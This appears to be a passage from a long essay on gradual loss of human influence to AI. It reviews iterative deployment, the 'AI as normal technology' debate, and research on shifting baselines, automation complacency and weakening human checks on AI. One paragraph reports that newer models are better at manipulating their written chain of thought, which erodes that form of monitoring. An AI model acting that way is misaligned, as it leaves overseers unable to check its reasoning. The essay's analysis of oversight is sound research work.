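OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) made the original argument that a gradual transition lets people and governments see what is happening, try the systems for themselves, adapt the economy and write regulation. They can also work out what they want while the stakes are fairly low. The paper argues that planning everything in advance would be worse, because most expert predictions about AI have been wrong. By releasing weaker systems first, OpenAI hoped to keep the world from having only one chance to get it right.

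In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI says it used to imagine AGI arriving at a single moment, when systems would go from toy problems to changing the world. In that case, the only way to practice safety would be to treat weak systems as though they were dangerous, and OpenAI gives this as its reason for holding back GPT-2 in 2019. It now sees AGI as one point in a long series of increasingly useful systems, so the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, disputes this history. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* (2025) reports his view that the staged release of GPT-2 was already iterative. If he is right, a company can hold a model back without giving up on learning through release.

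The argument works well for faults that show up in use. When millions of people try a chatbot, some will find ways to make it help with fraud, and the company can close those gaps before it releases something stronger. It is much less clear that the method can detect a loss of influence. OpenAI learns from complaints, misuse reports and tests of its models, but a town council that has stopped reading its AI system's reports will not complain about that.

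When developers learn from the current system to build the next one, their baseline can also shift. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), calls the company's GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than the model before it, but warns that progress on alignment may not keep far enough ahead of progress in intelligence. He also reports that a main method of supervision is getting weaker: reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, called its chain of thought. Newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down, and they are better at manipulating what they do write. Each model can therefore improve on the last while people become less able to check the models.

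In its 2023 plan, OpenAI warned that even if the transition started slowly, it would probably happen "pretty quickly in the final stages", and promised more caution as its systems came closer to AGI. The blogger Scott Alexander was unimpressed by the promise. In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), he asked readers to imagine ExxonMobil pledging to do everything environmentalists want once climate change starts to be a real threat.

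In 2026 OpenAI's leaders showed some of this caution, at least in words. In June Altman and Pachocki proposed an international organisation able to slow the most advanced AI development so that safety and society could keep pace. They compared AI with the car, which became broadly beneficial because societies added seatbelts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests. In September Pachocki wrote that no one was prepared for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence, and that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. This is an admission from inside the company that learning has fallen behind the releases, though it does not refute iterative deployment, which was always a method for using time.

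### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a reason for calm that doesn't depend on AI companies behaving well. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed societies enormously over decades while people stayed in control. The word "normal" misled some readers, and their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that it doesn't mean the effects will be mundane or predictable. Chatbots had already surprised most observers by becoming companions and reinforcing some users' delusions, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not happened.

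Their argument about speed separates inventing AI methods from building products and from the slower process of organisations changing how they work. Methods can improve suddenly without products or organisations changing as fast. Electric generators had been running for nearly 40 years before they made much difference to measured productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around the production line and then hire, train and manage people differently. Driverless cars took more than two decades because safety limited how fast developers could put them into harder traffic. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so an AI system has to learn it sector by sector, and sometimes firm by firm.

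This is strong evidence against the idea that a laboratory breakthrough will transform the economy within months. It is weaker evidence against gradual disempowerment, which assumes slow change. Williams, who sympathises with the sceptics, points out that their best arguments are about the speed and scale of change, not its direction. He also notes that the length of software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every three to four months since 2024, according to figures from the research organisation METR. Slow adoption of a fast-improving technology, like a transition that feels smooth, is compatible with either a benign path or a gradual loss of control.

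So the reassurance has to come from Narayanan and Kapoor's other claim, that people will keep control. They think there are few real tasks, such as chess, where AI can far outperform people who have AI tools of their own. If so, control is an ordinary engineering problem. They prefer audits, monitoring that calls in a person when something looks wrong, circuit breakers that halt a system at a preset limit, and access rules that give an AI system only what its task requires. They don't want a person to approve every decision, because they say the reviewer would end up approving decisions without checking them, or the system would lose out to a less safe competitor. They expect a growing part of human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it, much as factory workers moved from manual labour to running machines.

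Narayanan and Kapoor rely mainly on the market, with support from regulation, to make firms keep AI under control. They argue that badly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be good business, and that the risk of letting AI systems run long tasks from end to end will act as "a natural check against ceding too much control".

Market forces do punish bad automation, but this check responds to mistakes. A bank whose AI system makes better lending decisions than its staff did has no mistakes to correct, even if its managers no longer understand the decisions. The same is true of a government whose AI advisers draft good laws that no member of parliament could have written. The relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe comes from automation that works, as it does in both of these cases.

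Narayanan and Kapoor think slow harms such as concentration of power, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and democratic backsliding matter far more than a runaway AI. They judge these harms extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. They therefore differ from the pessimists less than the title of their essay suggests, since the disagreement is about whether societies could recover.

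They have since added conditions to their position. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 lecture, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He added that no milestone in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* a research organisation that will, among other things, look for early warnings of that discontinuity by giving AI agents open-ended research to do. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. The three still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but also write that institutions need serious reform to keep serving their purpose.

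They have also become less sure that anyone is using the time. The journalist Derek Thompson praised their essay, accepted what it said about jobs and asked what would follow if the rest were wrong. They replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that slow adoption does nothing to restrain attackers, who don't have to reorganise a company before causing harm. They don't expect a smooth transition by default. They recommend building resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, and they call the US government's efforts underwhelming. Even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, they had yet to see concrete federal action.

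### When gradual change helps

OpenAI and the two computer scientists both rely on people noticing a change for the worse, working out what caused it, and undoing or repairing it. Slowness helps only by giving people time to do this. So gradual change protects people if the change is visible, they can trace it to its cause, it is reversible, and someone with the power to reverse it has a reason to.

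Driverless cars meet all four conditions. A crash is obvious, and everyone knows whose car it was. A regulator can suspend a licence, and a company with a bad record loses business. Narayanan and Kapoor compare Waymo, which expanded cautiously and became the leader, with Cruise, which was more aggressive, lost its licence and prepared to shut down. They think safety partly explains the different outcomes.

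The recommendation systems that choose what people see on social media are a harder case. Many people believe these systems have done harm, but teenage unhappiness and political polarisation have many possible causes, and experts still disagree after years of research. Meanwhile, companies copied the most compelling feeds to keep up with rivals, and regulators were slow to act. Although the change was gradual and many people complained, nobody could hold the companies responsible without clear evidence that they had caused any harm.

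Even when the cause of a harm is clear, those who could prevent it may have no reason to act. Steamboat companies, mines and meatpackers in the 19th century ran unsafe businesses because the harm fell on workers and customers, and conditions improved once regulation made the companies bear the consequences. Between countries, the incentive to act depends on where the harm occurs. Nuclear power never set off a race like the one over nuclear weapons, which Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to accidents hurting people near the plant, who then turn against it.

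Reversibility is partly a matter of design, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend building systems whose actions people can undo. Undoing an action can restore a deleted file or a cancelled payment, but not a department that has dismissed the people who knew the work or a profession that has stopped training newcomers. These institutional losses are the ones that matter here, and they are easier to prevent than to repair. Keeping some staff in practice would help prevent them, but it costs money every year and looks wasteful for as long as the AI system works.

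A slow loss of human influence meets these conditions poorly. Nobody publishes a measure of it, and its causes are spread across thousands of sensible decisions in different organisations. Ordinary citizens have the best reason to reverse it, but if Kulveit and colleagues are right, citizens' leverage shrinks as the process goes on. The conditions are therefore easier to meet early than late. Extra time helps a society little unless it uses that time to measure the loss, retain skills and set rules on who is liable for harm.

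### Mowshowitz's reply

Altman's essay ends with the hope that humanity will scale "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence". Mowshowitz found this baffling from someone who also expects robots within a few years and superintelligence soon after. He agrees that life is not yet very strange, but doesn't think we can infer anything from this about what comes next. He argues that if the takeoff has begun, as Altman says, the present is the "calm before the storm", because being close to building something doesn't make the world look weird the way building it does.

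He attributes the calm to people having barely started using the AI they already have. Scams, fake videos and large productivity gains are all rarer than current AI would allow, mostly because people don't know what is possible and don't get round to trying it. OpenAI similarly calls the gap between what AI can do and how most people use it immense.

Narayanan and Kapoor find the same gap reassuring because it shows how slowly organisations adopt new tools. Mowshowitz sees it as change that is already possible but has yet to happen. Both could be right about the present. If closing the gap requires every hospital and law firm to reorganise its work, it will close slowly, as it did with electricity. But an AI agent capable enough to do the reorganising itself would remove much of the delay. Generators could not redesign factories, so the comparison with electricity does not apply to that case.

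Mowshowitz also doubts that workers will adapt. Altman expects people to find new jobs, as they did after the industrial revolution. Mowshowitz replies that if AI is better at the new jobs, it will do those too, except where the point is that a human does them.

To address worries about control, Altman proposes solving alignment and then spreading superintelligence widely, trusting a resilient society to learn from its mistakes. Mowshowitz asks what "society" means once its most capable minds are AI systems, and how spreading power widely would avoid gradual disempowerment. A few months earlier, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025), he had argued, like Kulveit and colleagues, that competition would push people to hand over authority to AI even if it were perfectly aligned. He predicts that companies will take the human out of the loop "once the human is not contributing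 ...".

This is surprisingly close to what Narayanan and Kapoor say about reviewers who come to approve work without checking it, or who lose to less careful rivals. They conclude that oversight should move to audits and monitoring, where a person's attention still makes a difference. Mowshowitz expects competition to weaken those too. He offers no evidence that it must, and it has not done so in aviation, where regulators held AI to existing safety standards. But aviation regulators had a century of practice and crashes that nobody could overlook. Regulators lack that experience, and such visible failures, for most of the work that offices are now handing to AI.

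## Studies of whether people notice slow change

The shifting-baseline formula assumes that people judge change against the recent past. Researchers have tested versions of that assumption using weather, jars of coins and coloured dots rather than AI.

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a "shifting baseline syndrome", in which each generation of scientists treats the fish stocks it first encountered as normal and measures decline only from that level. In his account, the baseline shifts as new scientists replace those who retire. If each person's sense of normal also drifts, the baseline could shift much faster.

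### Weather that people stop mentioning

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured how fast that drift is for temperature. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts by 12.8 million people in the continental United States from March 2014 to November 2016, and identified those about weather with a keyword search. For each county and week of the year, they used the average temperature of 1981–1990 as a reference. Some counties had warmed substantially since then, while others had barely changed or had cooled, so the researchers could compare places with similar temperatures but different temperature histories.

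People posted more about weather that was unusual for the place and season, but this effect faded when the unusual weather recurred year after year. In the coldest conditions, a week 3 °C below the reference drew extra posts at first, but none once a county had had such weeks for more than five years in a row. The effect faded faster for unusual heat, though that estimate is less precise and covers only humid places. From these posts, Moore and colleagues inferred that people base their idea of normal on the weather of two to eight years ago, with the most weight on years two to four.

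This estimate puts real numbers into the formula's moving average. If all seven years counted equally, the baseline would lag five years behind the present. A place that warmed by 0.05 °C a year would then never seem more than a quarter of a degree too warm, apart from ordinary variation. Moore and colleagues applied their own estimate to climate projections for a century of high emissions. The projected warming is very large relative to 1981–2010 but stays slightly above zero relative to the moving baseline, and in 26 per cent of years the weather would be cooler than people expected.

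People might stop mentioning odd weather because they have adapted to it. To check, Moore and colleagues scored the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme cold and humid heat made those posts gloomier and still did so after five to ten years, so people's mood had not adapted even though they had long since stopped remarking on the temperature.

This finding matters for AI because Altman, in his prediction, treats getting used to a change as a sign that it is manageable, and because companies learn from AI releases partly through complaints. If people stop complaining while they are still unhappy, a company that listens for complaints will conclude too early that its users have adapted.

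However, how often people post about the weather is a poor measure of whether they notice it changing. People don't make small talk about what everyone already knows, so someone who no longer tweets about mild winters may be well aware that winters used to be colder. Moore and colleagues also point out that they studied only average temperatures, and that storms, floods and wildfires may be harder to get used to. In what they call an initial result, they did find a hint that the moving baseline affects opinion as well as conversation. Belief in climate change across US counties was related to how warm recent weather was relative to that baseline, even after they allowed for total warming since the 1980s.

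### The coin jars

The experiment in Gino and Bazerman's *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (2009) comes closest to the worry about AI, but it has also fared worst. Participants acted as auditors. They looked at photographs of a jar of pennies, each with somebody's estimate of the jar's value, and approved or rejected the estimate. To approve it, they had to sign a statement that they believed it was within 10 per cent of the true value.

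The jar always held about $10. One group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds and then a jump to about $14. The other group saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 at the same point. Both groups saw identical numbers for the last six rounds, so a difference in approvals would have to come from how the estimates had reached $14. In most versions approvers earned 4 per cent of any estimate they accepted, but one time in ten the computer checked, and a false approval then cost them $5. Knowingly approving a $14 estimate therefore earned them only about 6 cents on average.

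The paper reports four studies, and in every one the gradual group approved more of the inflated estimates.

| Study | Participants | How approvers earned money | Approval after gradual change | Approval after sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | A share of what they approved | 52% | 24% |
| 2 | 74 | A share of what they approved | 43% | 12% |
| 3 (half the sample) | 148 in all | A share of what they approved | 56% | 32% |
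| 3 (other half) | | A flat fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | $1 for each correct judgement | 19% | 3% |

In the second study, participants then made their own estimates of the jars. The gradual group's estimates averaged $11.14 and the sudden group's $10.23, so the gradual group may have partly come to believe the estimates it had been approving. In the third study, the gradual group also spent less time on each decision (5.6 seconds against 7.4).

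These figures are no longer reliable, because a direct replication of one representative study did not confirm the original. Bazerman, who took part in the replication, reported this in February 2025 on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors report where their data came from, and wrote that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims". The site also records that Gino took part in collecting the data for all four studies and that Bazerman never had the raw data. His note does not accuse anyone of inventing the coin-jar data. Uri, Joe and Leif (2023), in *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* on the blog Data Colada, introduced their evidence of fraud in four papers that Gino had co-written, and she later lost her tenure at Harvard (*Science and Religious Dogmatism*, 2025).

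Simons (2000) showed that people frequently fail to notice gradual changes that happen in front of their eyes. Gino and Bazerman cite this finding, which partly inspired their experiment but does not depend on it. However, a person watching a scene change slowly has no earlier copy to compare it with, whereas an office that has kept its files does have one.

### A slope that did not slip

Other researchers have looked for slippery slopes in dishonesty, with mixed results. In *Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things*, Rose, Rose and colleagues (2020) cited the coin-jar paper as support for the idea, then tested it on people closer to real finance. They gave 65 practising controllers, the managers who oversee a company's accounts, and 69 executive MBA students a scenario in which they could overstate earnings. Only some participants first broke a minor rule.

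When the chief financial officer in the scenario was kind and relaxed about targets, committing a minor violation first did not change how many people misreported. When the officer was harsh and aggressive, people who had committed the violation were less likely to misreport than people who hadn't, which is the opposite of a slippery slope.

Rose and colleagues then asked auditors to assess the risk of fraud in the same scenario, and the auditors did not react to the earlier violation. They had little reason to, because it had not made the executives any more likely to misreport. But the experiment had only one small step before the large one, and a long series of steps might work differently.

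Welsh and colleagues (2015), in *The Slippery Slope*, reported that people's own misconduct grows through small steps. Big Think quotes researchers describing an experiment of this kind, in which half the participants cheated for 25 cents a problem in the first round and 60 per cent cheated for $2.50 a problem in the last. Among people who had no chance to cheat until the last round, only about 30 per cent cheated. The gap is large, but the second group also had no practice at cheating.

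In one respect this is a better model of delegation than the coin jars, because a manager who hands a little more to an AI system each quarter is taking the steps rather than watching someone else take them. Welsh and colleagues also explain the growth differently, attributing it to moral disengagement, in which people find reasons why each act is acceptable. Someone who does this has noticed the change and excused it, so pointing out how far things have moved might not help much.

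### When speed makes no difference

The coin-jar experiment was supposed to show that people miss slow change but notice sudden change. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found a kind of moving baseline that occurs whether change is slow or sudden.

In their first study, 21 students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, and said whether each was blue or not. The dots ran from very purple to very blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue ones rarer for some of the students, and those students began to call purplish dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The judgements of students who saw a steady mix did not change. The effect persisted when the researchers told people in advance that blue dots would become rarer, and when they paid people to keep their judgements consistent.

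Levari and colleagues then tested harder judgements. As threatening faces became rare in a series of 800, participants began to see neutral faces as threatening. In another study, participants acted as an ethics board and ruled on 240 research proposals. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, they rejected ambiguous ones they would have approved earlier.

Two variations are directly relevant to AI. In one, the researchers cut the share of blue dots abruptly instead of gradually, and the effect was the same. People's standards followed the recent mix of examples, however fast it changed. In the other, they made blue dots more common, and people became less willing to call a dot blue.

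So the direction of change matters more than the pace. If AI systems make serious mistakes less and less often, people may start to treat smaller mistakes as serious, which would help keep them alert. The feared outcome with delegation is more like the variation with more blue dots. As decisions without a human reviewer become common, people may need a more extreme case before they think a person should have reviewed it.

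The analogy between dots and government offices also depends on feedback, which differs between them. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) noted that many earlier studies had found the opposite effect. In a simulated airport search, for instance, people missed far more weapons when the share of bags containing one fell from 50 per cent to 2 per cent. Rare targets had made those searchers less inclined to say yes, whereas Levari's students had become more inclined to.

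Lyu and colleagues suspected that feedback explained the difference. They tested 60 people online, kept 51 for the analysis, and cut the share of blue dots from 50 per cent to 10 per cent. Without feedback, people widened their idea of blue, as Levari's students had done. When the computer told them after each answer whether they were right, they narrowed it. They could tell the colours apart as well as ever, and only the point at which they said "blue" had moved. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how seldom they are saying "blue" and start saying it more readily, while people with feedback notice their false alarms and say it less readily.

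A person who reviews an AI system's work and repeatedly learns that the items they flagged were fine is in much the same position as the group with feedback. They could become less willing to flag anything, even though the system's errors are as easy to see as before. This is the opposite of the reassuring result, and it would come from ordinary learning, even in an attentive reviewer.

Lyu's experiments were preregistered, with the plan published before data collection, and they reproduced the original result without feedback. But Levari was a co-author, and in a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, the widening disappeared for people who had done the feedback part first. On the site of FORRT, a network that promotes open and repeatable research, one researcher commented in March 2026 that the analysis of the first study was easy to reproduce from the original data, but that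 a student had failed to get the effect with new online participants. The effect is probably real in the laboratory, but there is no reason to expect it to be the same size in an office.

### From individuals to institutions

These studies test individuals who rely only on their own memory. Institutions also have written records and long-serving members who can describe how things used to work.

A society can notice slow change by measuring it. Scientists used temperature records going back to the 19th century to detect warming that individuals would struggle to sense. *Growing climate change risk concerns with rising regional disparities in China* compares a 2010 survey of 11,783 people with a 2023 survey of 4,050 and finds that concern about climate change rose. News reports and science lessons probably contributed more to that rise than people's memories of past summers.

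Knowing about a slow change has not reliably made people feel it is urgent, though. Grist reports that climate change ranked near the bottom of 22 issues in a Gallup poll before the 2024 US presidential election. Moore and colleagues point out that governments tend to act in short periods when public attention is high, so a problem that never surprises anyone may never get that attention. Rachit Dubey, a psychologist who studies how people perceive climate change, told Grist that a bigger danger than waking up too late is that climate change "never becomes the problem".

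No public record of delegation to AI exists yet, but delegation is easier to undo than warming, because an office that notices in time can put a reviewer back.

An experiment on delegation would be more informative than any of these comparisons. Two groups of office workers would end up with the same AI system making the same decisions, with the same hidden errors. One group would get there in ten small steps and the other in one. If slowness matters, the first group would accept an arrangement that the second would reject. A third group would also move in small steps, but with a note of the original arrangement always in view. If this group objected as often as the one that changed all at once, a simple reminder would be enough to correct for a shifting baseline.

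### The lake that stopped freezing

The closest match to that third group comes from an experiment on charts in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, 2025). The idea came partly from Lake Carnegie in Princeton, New Jersey, a town with no floods or wildfires to make people think about the climate. But long-term residents told Grace Liu, then an undergraduate, about skating on the lake, and she found in newspaper archives that skating had declined sharply over a century. According to *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the team's own account, this led them to ask whether yes-or-no records are especially good at getting people to notice slow change.

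Participants learned about a fictional town with cold winters and a tradition of skating on its lake. Half saw a chart of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the other half saw a chart of whether the lake froze each year in that period. The researchers matched the data so that both charts showed equally strong trends.

People who saw the freezing record rated the impact of climate change on the town at 7.5 out of 10 on average, against 6.6 for those who saw temperatures, according to SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*. With real records from lakes at risk of losing their ice, the ratings were 7.8 and 6.7. Across the main experiments, which had 799 participants, the difference was 0.40 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). People who saw only the freezing record also perceived a larger rise in temperature than people who saw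 the temperatures themselves.

In a follow-up with 398 people, Liu and colleagues asked whether participants could see a point at which the pattern changed. SciComm Bites reports that 73 per cent of those shown the freezing record could, compared with 56 per cent of those shown the temperatures. People who saw such a point rated the impact higher, whichever chart they were shown. The data contained no sudden shift, and Liu and colleagues call the impression of one an "illusion".

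These results fit poorly with the boiling-frog story, which the researchers themselves use. People who saw the smooth temperature line rated the impact slightly lower than the other group did, but they still gave it 6.6 out of 10, and more than half of them saw a turning point. People can notice a gradual trend when they see the whole record.

The experiment also suggests a remedy, which is to compare each year with a fixed point. Water freezes at the same temperature every year, so whether a lake froze doesn't depend on how people remember earlier winters. Whether a winter seems mild does, because people compare it with the last few winters, and Moore and colleagues showed how quickly that baseline shifts. Dubey, one of Liu's co-authors, writes in *How clear and simple data visualizations bring the climate crisis home* that a switch from freezing to not freezing "captures a threshold". He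 recommends other displays that work in a similar way, such as a record of which Christmases in a city were white, or maps of Arctic sea ice in 1980, 2000 and 2019. Climate stripes, another of his examples, colour each year by how it compares with the average for 1961–2010.

Liu and colleagues did not test this remedy directly. Both of their charts covered the full 80 years, so everyone could see the starting point, and the experiment can't separate the effect of a fixed threshold from the effect of showing a simple yes or no. The case for a fixed point comes from reading their results together with Moore's. They also measured only ratings, and *Informing the Boiling Frog* leaves to future work whether a more striking chart leads anyone to act.

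For AI, the equivalent of the temperature line is a percentage, such as the share of benefit claims that a person reviews. It might fall from 96 to 93 to 91 without any single year's figure making the news. The equivalent of the lake is a yes-or-no question that an office asks every year from a fixed starting date, such as whether the staff ran the service for a week with the AI system switched off, or whether a named person read every refusal before it went out. A no after several years of yeses is clearly a change.

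Whoever picks the yes-or-no question can influence the answer. A campaigner can choose a threshold that an office is about to cross for harmless reasons, and the office can choose one it will never cross. The change also has to show up early enough for people to compare it with the past. Lake Carnegie was a useful signal because Princeton's winters are close enough to freezing that the lake stopped icing over while people who had skated on it were still alive to be asked. A lake in the far north would have frozen every year until very late in the warming. Similarly, a good yes-or-no test for an AI system starts to fail while the office still has staff who know how to do the work.

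## Experiments on how people check and depend on AI

An office that notices it has drifted away from human review can bring back a reviewer, but this helps only if the reviewer still checks closely and still knows the work. Researchers have studied both attention and skill in randomised trials with recruiters, programmers, students and paid volunteers.

The worry is that reliance on AI could reinforce itself. When an AI system is usually right, people check it less and do less of the work themselves. With less practice, their judgement weakens, and relying on the AI then looks more sensible because they have less judgement of their own to compare it with. There is fairly good experimental evidence that reliable output leads people to check less. Experiments also show that less practice weakens skill, though with some exceptions and only over minutes or weeks. The idea that weaker skill leads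 to more reliance is mostly inference, and no trial has followed people through the whole cycle.

### A problem older than chatbots

Automation complacency means checking a machine less carefully because it has usually been right. Research on it began with cockpits and control rooms. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work turns an operator into a supervisor while taking away the experience a supervisor needs when the machine fails.

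Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh produced complacency in a laboratory. Forty people steered and managed fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automated system monitored for faults. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability caught far fewer of its failures than people whose automation alternated between high and low reliability. When watching for faults was their only task, people did well with either kind of automation. According to the summary in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey later treated complacency as a matter of attention, with people looking less at whatever the machine is handling.

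These machines were alarms and gauges that did not write fluent prose, and people didn't always trust them too much. Complacency is mainly a problem with reliable machines. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people often underrate an aid that makes occasional mistakes, perhaps because they expect machines to be perfect. An aid that is right less than about 70 to 75 per cent of the time can even leave people worse off than having no aid.

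### Better AI, less checking

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether better AI makes professionals careless. He hired 181 recruiters to judge 44 job applications each on mathematical ability alone, with a bonus for accuracy. Some worked without AI, and others got AI recommendations that were right about 75 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent, or always. He told those with AI how accurate it was.

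Recruiters with AI did better on average than recruiters without it. But those whose AI was 75 per cent accurate judged applicants more accurately than those whose AI was 85 per cent accurate. They spent longer on each application, opened more of it and copied the AI less often. The difference in accuracy was clear on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence, but weaker when Dell'Acqua counted only whether each decision was right. Most of the difference came from experienced recruiters.

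His model shows how this can happen without anyone being foolish. The AI gives each candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1, and its precision *a* sets how well the scores separate suitable candidates from unsuitable ones. If half of all candidates are suitable, the chance that a particular one is suitable is

P = sᵃ⁻¹ / [sᵃ⁻¹ + (1 − s)ᵃ⁻¹]

The recruiter can accept the AI's verdict or pay a cost to find the right answer. Suppose checking costs a tenth of what a right decision is worth. The recruiter then checks only when P lies between 0.1 and 0.9, which gives these results:

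| Precision *a* | AI right on its own | Cases the recruiter checks | Recruiter and AI right together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 80% | 99.0% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 41% | 98.4% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 20% | 98.9% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.3% | 99.97% |

As the AI improves, joint accuracy dips and then recovers, but checking does not. By the last row, the recruiter looks into three cases in a thousand. Checking this rarely is a good use of time if the AI's remaining mistakes are ordinary, but it offers little protection if the AI reliably does something its owners would not want, because the model counts only decisions that are right or wrong by an agreed standard.

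Radiologists can be misled after a much shorter run of good advice. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, which the readers believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. Every reader saw the ten correct suggestions, so we can't tell from this study how much those ten contributed to the readers' deference. The rate of planted errors was also high.

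Replacing the human reviewer with another AI system doesn't solve the problem. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), researchers told AI reviewers the true error rate in the drafts they were checking, then counted how often the reviewers looked up a figure. In 96 per cent of 120 reviews, the AI made either all nine lookups needed to cover every line or none. It stopped checking as the error rate fell from 5 to 2 per cent. When it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it always fixed the error.

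People also miss a larger share of targets when those targets are rare, which is why they missed weapons in the simulated airport searches. Adding reviewers may not help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes a study in which people labelled images. When only 10 per cent of the images contained the target, pooling more people's judgements raised the miss rate, because the typical reviewer was already missing the target. The study did not include planted AI mistakes, so applying its result to people who review AI is an inference.

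### Confident and wrong

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied whether reviewers know when they are checking less, which would allow them to correct for it. Thirty-six people each completed six small programming tasks with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code by itself. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

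Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. The seven advanced programmers caught 57 per cent and the six beginners 17 per cent, but people who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did.

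Participants had some idea of how thoroughly they had checked. Sixteen of them caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking almost one point out of five more thorough on the one they caught. So a reviewer may sense that a check was quicker than usual and still feel sure that nothing is wrong.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave call accepting AI answers with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They ran three experiments with more than 1,300 people, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026). Gizmodo reports that participants accepted the AI's correct answers 93 per cent of the time and its wrong ones 80 per cent of the time, and that those who used it were more confident than those who didn't. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes five further experiments, in which access to AI advice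 almost stopped people from admitting that they didn't know, although the advice was usually wrong. When no money was at stake, people with the AI answered more questions than people without it and got fewer right.

These experiments gave people wrong advice far more often than a good commercial system would. They show how people respond to wrong answers, but they don't measure how often wrong answers occur in ordinary use.

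### After the help went away

Checking also depends on skill and the willingness to use it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, April 2026) reports three trials with 1,222 people in the United States, recruited through an online platform.

In the first trial, participants worked through 15 fraction problems. One of the two groups, the control, worked alone. The other had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems, preloaded with each solution, so participants could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The AI then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers, so Liu and colleagues took skipping as a sign of giving up.

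People with the AI solved more problems and skipped fewer while they had it. On the last three problems the pattern reversed.

| Trial | People analysed | Solved alone: after AI help / control | Gap in standard deviations | Skipped: after AI help / control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 0.45 | 20% / 11% |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 0.20 | 10% / 7% |
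| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 0.42 | 8% / 1% |

The first trial overstates the effect. Liu and colleagues removed people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with the AI could pass by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 people from the control group and only six from the AI group. The second trial instead used a test taken before anyone had help. It also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples and then took it away, so that both groups lost a source of help. The gap in solving fell by more than half but remained, and six percentage points is the better estimate for fractions. The gap in skipping was no longer statistically significant, so the evidence on giving up is weaker than the evidence on performance.

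People's later results seemed to depend on how they had used the AI. In the second trial, 61 per cent said they had mainly asked it for answers. They later solved 65 per cent of the problems alone, compared with 76 per cent for people who had asked for hints and 77 per cent for the control group. People chose how to use the AI, so this comparison can't show that their choice caused the difference.

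Part of the gap may come from lack of practice, since the control group had just worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems unaided, one of which came up again in the final test. Liu and colleagues suggest two other explanations, which they did not test directly. People may get used to answers that arrive in seconds, so that working alone feels slower and harder than before and each use of the AI makes the next more tempting. They may also not find out what they can do if they never struggle with a problem.

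Liu and colleagues compare the long-run danger to the boiling frog, because "each incremental act feels costless" until the total is hard to reverse, and they describe their findings as cognitive evidence for gradual disempowerment. However, the trials gave participants AI help and removed it within fifteen minutes, and nobody retested them the next day. The trials show that brief help can have harmful effects, but the claim that these effects accumulate is a forecast, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

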